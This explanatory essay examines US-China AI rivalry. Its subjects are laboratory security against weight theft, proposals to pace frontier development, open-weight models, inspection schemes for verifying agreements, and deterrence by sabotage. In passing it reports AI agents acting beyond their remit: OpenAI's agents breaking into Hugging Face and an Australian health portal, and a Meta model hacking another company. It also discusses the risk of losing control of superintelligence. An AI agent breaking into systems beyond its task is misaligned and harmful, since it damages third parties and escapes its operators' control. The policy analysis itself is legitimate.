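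The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that asking the United States to slow down is in tension with asking it to widen its lead. The two requests are compatible if the lead grows because China advances more slowly or steals less. The bigger problem is that Amodei wants a year or two, and the lead is only about half a year. ChinaTalk's estimate implies that even if American companies could stop Chinese developers from following them at all, the lead would be 13 to 14 months. That is near the bottom of Amodei's range, and using all of it would leave the Americans with no lead.

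So the full year or two probably requires China to slow down as well. Amodei proposes coordinating with China in four stages, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. He repeated the proposal in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he also insisted on keeping export controls during any talks and called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

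Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, thinks Amodei's plan relies too much on what the United States can do alone. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race, American laboratories would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Nobody knows how many years the safety work needs, so Lifland's estimate is a judgement, as is Amodei's. But security matters in both plans, and most of all in Lifland's fallback, because the American lead would then be the only source of extra time.

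### Whether the time would go to safety

A secure lead over China does not oblige American laboratories to use it for safety. Keeping Chinese spies out does not stop these laboratories from competing with each other, and a company that is six months ahead of its Chinese rivals may be only weeks ahead of the next American one. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that every week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to release something better and win over its customers, investors and researchers. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone slowed down.

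OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 gives some evidence for both sides. When the company found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. This is roughly what supporters of pacing have in mind, though on a small scale. But 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had told the company they could not determine whether it was safe. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

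The government may not want to use the lead for safety either. President Trump opposed slowing down and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Several people in Washington told Qian that the United States should first extend its lead, through stricter export controls and action against distillation, and would then be more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

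In principle, the lead has to cover the time that safety work will take, plus a margin for surprises. A country that wants to spend three months on safety work and still be three months ahead needs a six-month lead, which is about what the United States has. A government that meant to slow down could announce in advance how large a lead it needed, and voters could hold it to that figure. If it only ever says that the lead should be larger, Qian's suspicion seems justified.

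Legislation would make it easier for a company to slow down, because its competitors would have to do the same. Amodei's November essay calls for a law with five elements, including risk assessments, embedded evaluators and a speed limit that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. His proposals also draw suspicion because his company, Anthropic, could benefit from them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Rules that held every company at its present speed would help Anthropic keep its lead, and measures against theft and distillation would protect its revenue. This conflict of interest does not make his argument wrong, but it is a good reason for someone other than the laboratories to set the limits.

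Security would also make a law regulating frontier AI less risky for the country that passes it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that strong chip controls and very strong protection for weights could make international cooperation unnecessary, "at least in the short term". The federal government could then regulate frontier AI at home without fearing that someone else would build it abroad. The qualification is sensible because a rival that cannot steal a model may still catch up by itself.

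### Keeping weights where another country can check them

If the United States does need China to slow down, secrecy is a problem, because Chinese officials would struggle to tell a secured laboratory that has slowed down to test its models from one working at full speed. Chinese leaders might also see a large, well-guarded American lead as what Bauschard calls a closing window, and feel pressed to act before it closes. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run newspaper Global Times has already described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

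China would also have to want an agreement. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, which Amodei expects, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when its chip supply is cut. Better security could make a sprint less likely to succeed, but it would not give Chinese leaders a new reason to fear an accident, as sharing evidence about accidents might. The New Indian Express complains that Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips and only one sentence on sharing such evidence with Beijing. In November he welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

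Even willing governments would need a way to catch cheating. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that a pacing agreement with China could never be verified, and so would slow only the United States. The New Indian Express makes a narrower version of this objection. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, the American-Soviet arms talks that capped missiles, which satellites can count. But a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

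Scher and Thiergart would rely on inspectors inside the data centres. The inspectors would first find the chips by visiting declared sites, counting the chips there and installing cameras to make sure none were removed. Chips are easier to track than secret buildings because few companies make them, and export controls help by keeping them in fewer countries. The inspectors would then check what the chips were being used for.

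Laboratory security matters for finished models because inspectors can't know how a country is using a model unless they know about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart think a promising approach is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a particular data centre, and then to monitor that data centre closely. If a copy gets out, whether thieves take it or the owner secretly moves it to a military site, inspectors could miss how it is used, however closely they watch the declared data centre. Each country would therefore have a reason to want the other's laboratories to be secure. Each would also need to test the other's security for itself, because a government that meant to cheat would claim that its weights had not moved.

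Some hardware could serve both purposes. Scher and Thiergart describe connecting a group of chips, for example 128, to each other at high speed while allowing very little data in or out of the group. The chips could still answer questions in text, which takes up little space, but they could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. The same limit would slow the theft of model weights. If the hardware allowed only enough output for 100,000 tokens of text a second, at about four bytes each, a two-terabyte file of weights would take about 58 days to leave, even if the group sent nothing else. A theft that slow would be much easier to notice than one that took an afternoon, though these figures are only illustrative.

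Inspectors could also ask a data centre for a record of its work and rerun part of it to check that the record was true. They would need to do this on computers that both sides trusted not to leak the contents, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". RAND's highest security level rules out all but the most reliable suppliers, and American and Chinese security officials would be very unlikely to count each other's companies among them. Inspections are also an opportunity to spy, since inspectors who learn enough about a security system to vouch for it also learn something about how to break it. Negotiators would have to decide how much access to allow in return for how much confidence, and would probably have to relax the strictest forms of secrecy a little.

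Confinement also works only for secret weights. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, most of China's leading AI companies publish their best models, and no inspector can watch every copy of a file that anyone can download. An agreement would therefore have to stop publication above some level of capability, which would be a major concession for companies that depend on publication for their popularity. Algorithmic insights can't be confined to a data centre either, so somebody who knows how to train a strong model could try to do it secretly on many small groups of chips at different sites. Scher and Thiergart mention groups of about 5,000 chips and warn that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

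They believe that, given enough political will, countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement very soon if they had to, but most of the technical tools need years of research first. They think engineers could probably design and test one of the more promising tools, a tamper-proof processor attached to each AI chip, in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They list securing weights against theft among the tasks governments must start early. But Amodei worries about what AI agents could do within six to twelve months. An agreement on that timescale would have to rely mostly on inspectors whom both governments allowed to visit data centres, count chips, and interview staff.

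## The view that openness and speed matter more than secrecy

Some people in industry and government doubt that the laboratories' secrets are worth keeping, an assumption shared by advocates of strict security whether they want to race or to slow down. These skeptics think AI capabilities spread within months regardless of security, and that a country gains power from AI mainly by using it widely. They also think secrecy slows research and leaves too much power with a few companies. They would prefer the United States to build quickly, publish many of its models and make them available to as many people as possible.

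People often conflate three claims in this debate, but someone can accept one and reject the others. OpenAI, for example, signed a statement defending open-weight models but keeps its own best models closed.

| Claim | What a laboratory would do if it were true | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should publish some models | Release some weights, and perhaps still guard the rest | Whether a published model of a given strength helps defenders more than attackers |
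| Theft does little harm | Spend less on guarding weights and insights | How soon rivals match a model's most dangerous abilities without stealing it, and what they could do with it before then |
| Security costs more than it saves | Avoid the strictest measures, even if theft is harmful | How much strict security slows research, compared with how much of the lead it protects |

### The joint statement of July 2026

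In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the American frontier. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models to prevent a crippling cyber incident and preserve the American lead, according to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. Twenty-five companies and other organisations responded on 24 July with a joint statement, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also lists Amazon, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according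 to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

The signatories argue that the United States will lead in AI if the technology spreads to every part of its economy, and that open weights help it spread. A business can run a cheap specialised model for most tasks and pay frontier prices only for the problems that need them. It can keep its data private and avoid being locked in to one supplier. The signatories also think openness improves security, because defenders need models about as good as the attackers', and outside researchers can find flaws in a model they can examine. They argue that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

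They ask the government to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, along with shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They defend distillation as a normal technique but want targeted legal and commercial rules against unlawful copying from closed models.

The statement's other safeguards are weak. Its signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they are public, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They mention evaluation, red teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses) and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but they do not ask for compulsory testing before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when a developer can withdraw a dangerous product, but much harder to defend when nobody can recall the weights.

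The statement is compatible with guarding the models that companies keep closed. The possibility of a breach is a reason to protect those models better as well as to publish some others.

Forlini doubts that the signatories' motives are purely public-spirited. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and the software company Replit, which builds on other companies' models, would welcome lower prices. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since it sells access to closed models.

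Three days after the statement, Anthropic published a reply by Amodei. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and argued that stopping American businesses from using them would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but thought broad access to powerful models was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His main example was biology, where an attacker might quickly produce a pandemic virus while the defence took years. He wanted compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

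The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Amodei's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but warned that restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers. It favoured regulating models according to their capabilities and risks, whether or not their weights are open, which is roughly what Amodei's tests would do. He and the signatories therefore disagree mainly about whether a developer should have to show that a model is safe enough before publishing it.

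### Tools that nobody can withdraw

The strongest recent argument for open weights is that US government restrictions can cut allies off from closed American models. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two best models in June and the company switched them off, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). An ally that relies on American models for its cyber defence could lose them within days. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one hedge against this. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that a government holding the weights no longer depends on a vendor's policies or finances.

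If American companies do not publish good models, these allies may well choose Chinese ones, which now dominate the open-weight category. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open models would hand other countries the lead in them. There is also a security problem, because a developer can train a model to behave maliciously. The security engineer Eric Rescorla therefore thinks it critical that trusted developers provide open models as well as closed ones (Rescorla, 2026, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*).

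However, an ally that has the file still needs chips to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that AI is safest when people and institutions can check each other's power. One person with superhuman hacking ability could break into almost anything, he writes, but if everyone had it, everyone could use it to repair their systems. He thinks the same is true of lawyers and businesses. He mentions that Hugging Face relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities after its recent security incident, the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

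Meta released a family of small open-weight models with the essay and said it would also publish Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Nolan (2026) suggests in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that the company may be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The timing was also awkward because one of Meta's models had hacked another company days earlier, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

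Zuckerberg's hacking example leaves out how long repairs take. An attacker can use a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital or water company may take months to fix its software. Rescorla thinks AI currently favours attackers in cybersecurity and may do so for some time. Zuckerberg partly allows for this. He expects defenders to have more compute than attackers and sometimes better models, and he wants laboratories to give the government early versions of new models so it can fix critical systems first. But defenders can have better models than attackers only if somebody keeps those models secret for a while. His near-term plan therefore needs good laboratory security, and giving the government early versions would create more copies to protect.

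### Whether theft matters if everyone catches up

David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former "AI czar", predicted before one of Trump's trips to China that Chinese models could have advanced cyber capabilities within six months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*. If he is right, a thief who steals a model with those capabilities gains about six months. Rescorla goes further and says preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical, because they can already run capable open models without restrictions, so he would concentrate on limiting the damage.

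Kimi K3 gives this argument some support. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Sacks noted that it was the first Chinese model to top Frontend Code Arena, a ranking of AI models. But it was much weaker than the best closed models at hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint assessment in which British and American government testers gave the model 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software. Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, while the best closed models managed it on about 20 of the 41. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole intrusion in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the strongest closed models.

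The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the comparison overstates what an ordinary customer could do with those models. This makes it more relevant to theft, because a thief running stolen weights would not face those safeguards either. In July 2026, a hacker would have gained a good deal more from stealing the best American model than from downloading Kimi K3. How much this matters depends on how long the gap lasts, which one test cannot show.

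How quickly China catches up also depends partly on copying. Amodei claims that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. If he is right, weak protection causes some of the catching up that people cite as a reason not to bother with protection.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives a different reason to worry less about who has the best model. He told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the leading countries in past industrial revolutions were those that spread general-purpose technologies most widely, not necessarily those that monopolised the newest inventions. General-purpose technologies are those with uses throughout the economy. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* draws on the history of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan, according to Good Authority's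 *Who will win the AI race* (2025). He emphasises education and training because an economy gains little from a new technology if too few people know how to apply it.

Ding also thinks China is worse at spreading technology than most accounts suggest, according to Lawfare. If so, a stolen model would help the Chinese economy less than its quality implies. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites figures from a Microsoft institute that fit this view fairly well. In November 2025, 26.3% of working-age people in the US used AI, compared with 15.4% in China, although China had about 2.6 times as many users in total.

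Ding (2023) limits the theory's scope, telling a Senate committee that his testimony was about long-run economic competition and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. A stolen hacking model, for example, could do its damage within weeks. Ding's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that one theft would decide which country becomes richer, but it does little to show that theft is harmless.

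A company can sell a model to hundreds of millions of people without giving any of them the weights, and Americans have taken up AI quickly in a market that closed models increasingly dominate. This weakens the case for publishing weights as a way to spread AI. Hazy Research (2025), a Stanford University group, makes a version of that case, arguing that America would lose a race towards centralisation and should spread its AI everywhere, partly through open source. Open weights probably help most where price, privacy or independence would otherwise put customers off.

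### Every month counts

The Trump administration's case for speed starts from competition. In August 2025, Sacks, then a White House adviser, called the situation "Goldilocks" because five major American companies were competing at the frontier and none had all the power (Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). He also expected open source to play a major role. By June 2026 he was more worried. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts," he said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, arguing against an "FDA for AI", an agency that would control AI somewhat as the Food and Drug Administration controls medicines. Trump had just signed an executive order under which companies could voluntarily share certain advanced models with the government.

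The argument is strongest against slow, compulsory approvals. If each new model waited three months for a permit, American customers and defenders would get it three months later, while Chinese developers kept working. Sacks repeated his warning after Kimi K3 came out. The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that China was closing the gap, but not because the United States had too much AI regulation (Marcus, *An open letter to David Sacks*). He seems right about federal approvals at least, because Trump's new framework was voluntary. Sacks may object to compulsion more than to delay. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* reports that when the laboratories talked of slowing down in September, he asked why they needed the government's permission (Bolt, 2026).

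If every month of the lead matters, though, the lead is also worth protecting from theft. A theft that let China catch up would erase six to nine months of it at once, more than most regulatory delays would. Laboratories can also guard their weights without a regulator approving their releases, so someone can oppose an "FDA for AI" and still support security.

The better argument against strict security is that compartmentalizing information and vetting staff slow research. Vetting may also drive talented foreign-born researchers to competitors abroad. These problems come mainly from protecting research insights, so a laboratory that reserved strict security for its model weights would avoid most of them.

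A rough calculation shows that whether strict security is worth the delay depends heavily on how much harm a theft would do. Suppose security slows research by 10%, the figure Aschenbrenner used as an example, so that a lab loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If a successful theft would erase a lead of six to nine months, the security is worthwhile when it cuts the yearly chance of such a theft by more than about 13 to 20 percentage points. If a theft would erase only a third of that lead, the security must cut the chance by about 40 to 60 points, which is possible only if theft is otherwise very likely. People who think theft does little harm therefore have reason to be sceptical of the strictest measures, even if these slow research only modestly. But those who think every month counts need to estimate how many months a theft would erase before they conclude that security is too slow.

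## The view that security justified by rivalry makes the rivalry worse

Some researchers argue that Chinese leaders will react to American laboratory security and to the reasons Americans give for it. If those leaders conclude that the United States is preparing to dominate China, they may spy harder, develop AI faster or even attack. These researchers are responding to a debate in which people usually take the threat from China as given and discuss how much protection it calls for.

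Political scientists call this kind of problem a security dilemma. No higher authority protects states from each other, so each has to guard itself. But what makes one state safer can make another feel less safe. The second state responds, the first takes the response as proof that it was right to worry, and both end up in more danger although neither wanted a conflict. In a 1978 article, Robert Jervis argued that the problem is worst when states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and when attacking is easier than defending.

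Missile defence is the classic example. Even a system that only shoots down incoming missiles can threaten a rival, because a country with a good enough system could strike first without fearing retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed in 1972 to limit such systems.

A closely guarded AI laboratory can raise a similar suspicion. Guards and isolated networks threaten nobody by themselves, but Chinese officials who cannot see inside do not know whether the laboratory is protecting a commercial product or the beginnings of a decisive weapon. Good security also stops China from copying the model, which may be its cheapest way to avoid falling behind.

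### If spying fails

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply this reasoning to proposals for a crash programme to build superintelligence, such as the one the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress in 2024. They borrow two assumptions from people who favour a race, without claiming that the first is true: the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and governments know this and want to survive. They then ask how China would respond.

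A weapon that could disable China's nuclear forces would put China at America's mercy, so Chinese leaders would have good reason to try to steal the American work or stop it before the weapon was ready. If spying works, China keeps pace and the United States gains little from the race. If security stops the spying, China may attack data centres or chip factories instead. Strict security could even make such an attack easier, because it tends to concentrate the project in fewer places.

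Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could race China without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what is at stake, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The United States might hide its progress, which is hard when a project needs so much electricity and so many chips. Or China might believe it could still win, which requires a race too close to leave time for safety work. Aschenbrenner partly relied on China not understanding the stakes, a fragile assumption because his own essay was public.

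Other outcomes are possible besides successful spying and war. Security can slow theft without stopping it, and a China that stayed six or seven months behind would not have caught up but would not be desperate either. An attack on American data centres would also risk a nuclear war, so Chinese leaders would have to be very confident that a particular project was about to become decisive. Experts who work on these models disagree about that, and foreign intelligence officers would know less. The argument applies much more strongly to a secret government programme with the declared aim of military dominance than to better security at a company that sells chatbots.

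War games offer some evidence of how people expect governments to behave. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on years of running the game Intelligence Rising. The game's facilitators came to worry that a state falling behind would launch a risky attack once its rival was about to deploy a transformative system. Players generally portrayed AI companies as more irresponsible than either government, and China as at least as careful about safety as the United States. These expectations may be weak evidence of what the Politburo would do.

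An AI race could also make existing disputes more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Taiwan is central to AI chip production, so a government that feared losing the race would have another reason to fight over the island.

### When holding back makes sense

Katzke and Futerman think both countries could avoid this, because superintelligence would endanger whoever built it. Its builders might lose control of it, or the few people who did control it might overthrow their own government. Each country would therefore prefer that neither built it, and would race only because it expected the other to. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, neither side gains by racing if the other holds back. The table applies the illustrative payoffs in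 *The Manhattan Trap* to the two countries, where higher numbers are better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| United States races | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Suppose American leaders think China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to them on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. They should hold back if *p* is more than one ninth, about 11%. With these payoffs, even quite unreliable inspections would be enough to prevent a race.

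But the numbers make being left behind only one point worse than a race, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the winner could do as it liked to the loser. If a country that held back alone got −100 instead of 0, it would need to be about 93% sure that the other would hold back too. Katzke and Futerman could fairly answer that a race might end in war or an uncontrollable AI, and so be nearly as bad as losing. If a race were worth −90 to each side, the required confidence would fall to about 56%. So the case for restraint depends on how much worse it is to lose a race than to take part in one, and people who agree that superintelligence is dangerous can still disagree about that.

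In another of their examples, which is closer to the choice a president might face, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government concerned only with national survival would build the superintelligence. If inspections could reduce the chance of China building one to below 10%, the same government would not build it.

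Inspections can also reveal too much, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about arms control for superintelligence because a project to build it would need enormous data centres, visible from outside and distinct from ordinary uses of AI. This argument was more persuasive in December 2024 than it is now, when a data centre that serves customers may also be doing automated AI research. Katzke and Futerman admit that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites.

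### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect states to interfere with a rival's bid for dominance, but they think the threat of interference could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Under the arrangement they describe, a country that tried to monopolise superintelligence could expect a rival to disable its project before it succeeded. Their name for this is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

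The rival could spy, carry out covert sabotage, launch open cyberattacks or physically attack data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think defending against all of these is hopeless. Burying a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push total costs to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and insiders could still get in. They would prefer both countries to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences.

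Their advice on model weights follows the same logic. They want laboratories to be able to stop well-resourced terrorists and insiders who would leak a model for ideological reasons, but call security against a superpower "implausible". Security at that level could take years to build. It would also drive out foreign researchers, and Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies. They say it would also make escalation more likely, presumably because a rival that can no longer watch a project can't tell when there is nothing to attack and may assume the worst.

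This advice probably corresponds to about SL3 on RAND's scale, which is roughly where the Financial Times' sources placed OpenAI and Anthropic. Following it would therefore require much less of the laboratories than a full lock-down. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the risk of Chinese theft partly because they fear a public leak more, since terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to make a biological weapon. But theft by China can lead to a public leak, because the United States cannot inspect or improve the security protecting the stolen copy.

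The historical evidence for MAIM is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not attack in either case, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's enrichment programme, fits their theory better, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them.

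Deterrence also requires both sides to know what will provoke an attack. Officials would have to judge when ordinary AI research had become a bid for dominance, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites other views of MAIM, including a paper by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the changes it would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are unpredictable enough to disguise sabotage. That unpredictability could also lead engineers to suspect an attack when a run failed for innocent reasons, especially if they had been told to expect one.

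### Whether China is racing

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, he argues, but the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West and do not match how people in China describe AI competition. He thinks the race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies.

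He adds that many prominent people who tell the story gain from it, through investment or lighter regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a paper he co-wrote, cites Marc Andreessen, who argued against safety regulation by calling Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI. It also reports that Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with two others, has long argued that America must win. Fear of China has thus been used to argue for less regulation of laboratories as well as tighter security.

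People's motives for describing a race do not determine whether the description is true, and "fiction" seems too strong. *An AI race for strategic advantage*, by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), warned that race rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict, but acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected real changes, including China's announcement that it aimed to lead the world in AI. A country can want a leading AI industry without trying to be the first to build superintelligence, and the public evidence about China fits that description fairly well. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concluded that a race to AGI had not yet begun, although some people believed it had.

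Talk of an AI arms race can help to start one. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, warns that the idea of a race is powerful mainly because it can become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Katzke and Futerman point to a 2024 essay in which Amodei wanted democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese security official who read this and took it seriously would have a reasonable defensive motive to spy on Anthropic.

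### Beijing's account

The Chinese government presents itself as the threatened party. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's intelligence and secret police service, published an article on six major risks from AI. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He wrote that some countries could now find software flaws quickly and in large numbers, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

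Lohn told an American commission that China would have had to steal Mythos to learn what it could do. This is probably the clearest example of the security dilemma in the debate. An American hears a reason to guard the model more closely, while a Chinese official hears that the United States has a powerful hacking tool that China is not allowed to examine.

Chen's account leaves out China's own hacking. Beijing routinely denies carrying out offensive cyber operations, although Western governments and private researchers have attributed many to it. Martin also describes leaked documents that appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' critical infrastructure. The first risk Chen listed was to China's political system, from people who use AI to spread rumours and stir up opposition. American laboratories could do little to relieve that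 fear, however they secured their models.

Beijing objects more to restrictions on China than to security at American companies. Chen criticised export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and called AI an "international public good". *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned the same month of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. Washington could improve protection for weights without imposing the threatened restrictions, because better protection would not limit what Chinese companies can sell or buy. The complaint about closed systems comes closest to an objection to secrecy, but it also serves the interests of Chinese companies whose main products are open.

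Little is publicly known about how Chinese laboratories guard their staff and secrets. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States over security concerns. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly worry that a researcher from an American laboratory might visit a hostile country and be pressured to disclose secrets before being allowed to leave. Each government can defend its caution as a response to the other's spies. But if researchers stop meeting, each country loses an ordinary way of learning that the other is less threatening than it feared.

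### What the AI dialogue has produced

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a modest remedy at their Washington summit in September 2026. Their governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promised a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for all AI, and the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Chinese foreign ministry did not adopt the American wording but said it respected it, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

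The announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported a speech in which the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were still establishing the channel. He expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command. So by mid-November the dialogue had produced an agreed agenda and a promised channel, but no announced limits on AI development and no inspections.

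A working channel would need more than a telephone line. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Such a case had become realistic, since Australia said after the Hugging Face break-in that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. If an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital, a quick and credible explanation might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack.

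The channel would do much less about theft. China is unlikely to report its own spies, and a laboratory that disclosed an incident in detail could reveal how its systems work. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel that the summit's limited results might already be nearly as much as the relationship could bear. He said China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

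### Guarding models without a race

People who want stronger security can reply that theft does not depend on rhetoric. The Harvard and Berkeley catalogue of Chinese industrial espionage begins in 1995, long before anyone in Washington talked about a race to superintelligence. A Chinese company that is behind its American competitors has a commercial reason to want their methods, even if its government does not seek dominance. Criminals and terrorists would also want the model weights even if relations with China were excellent.

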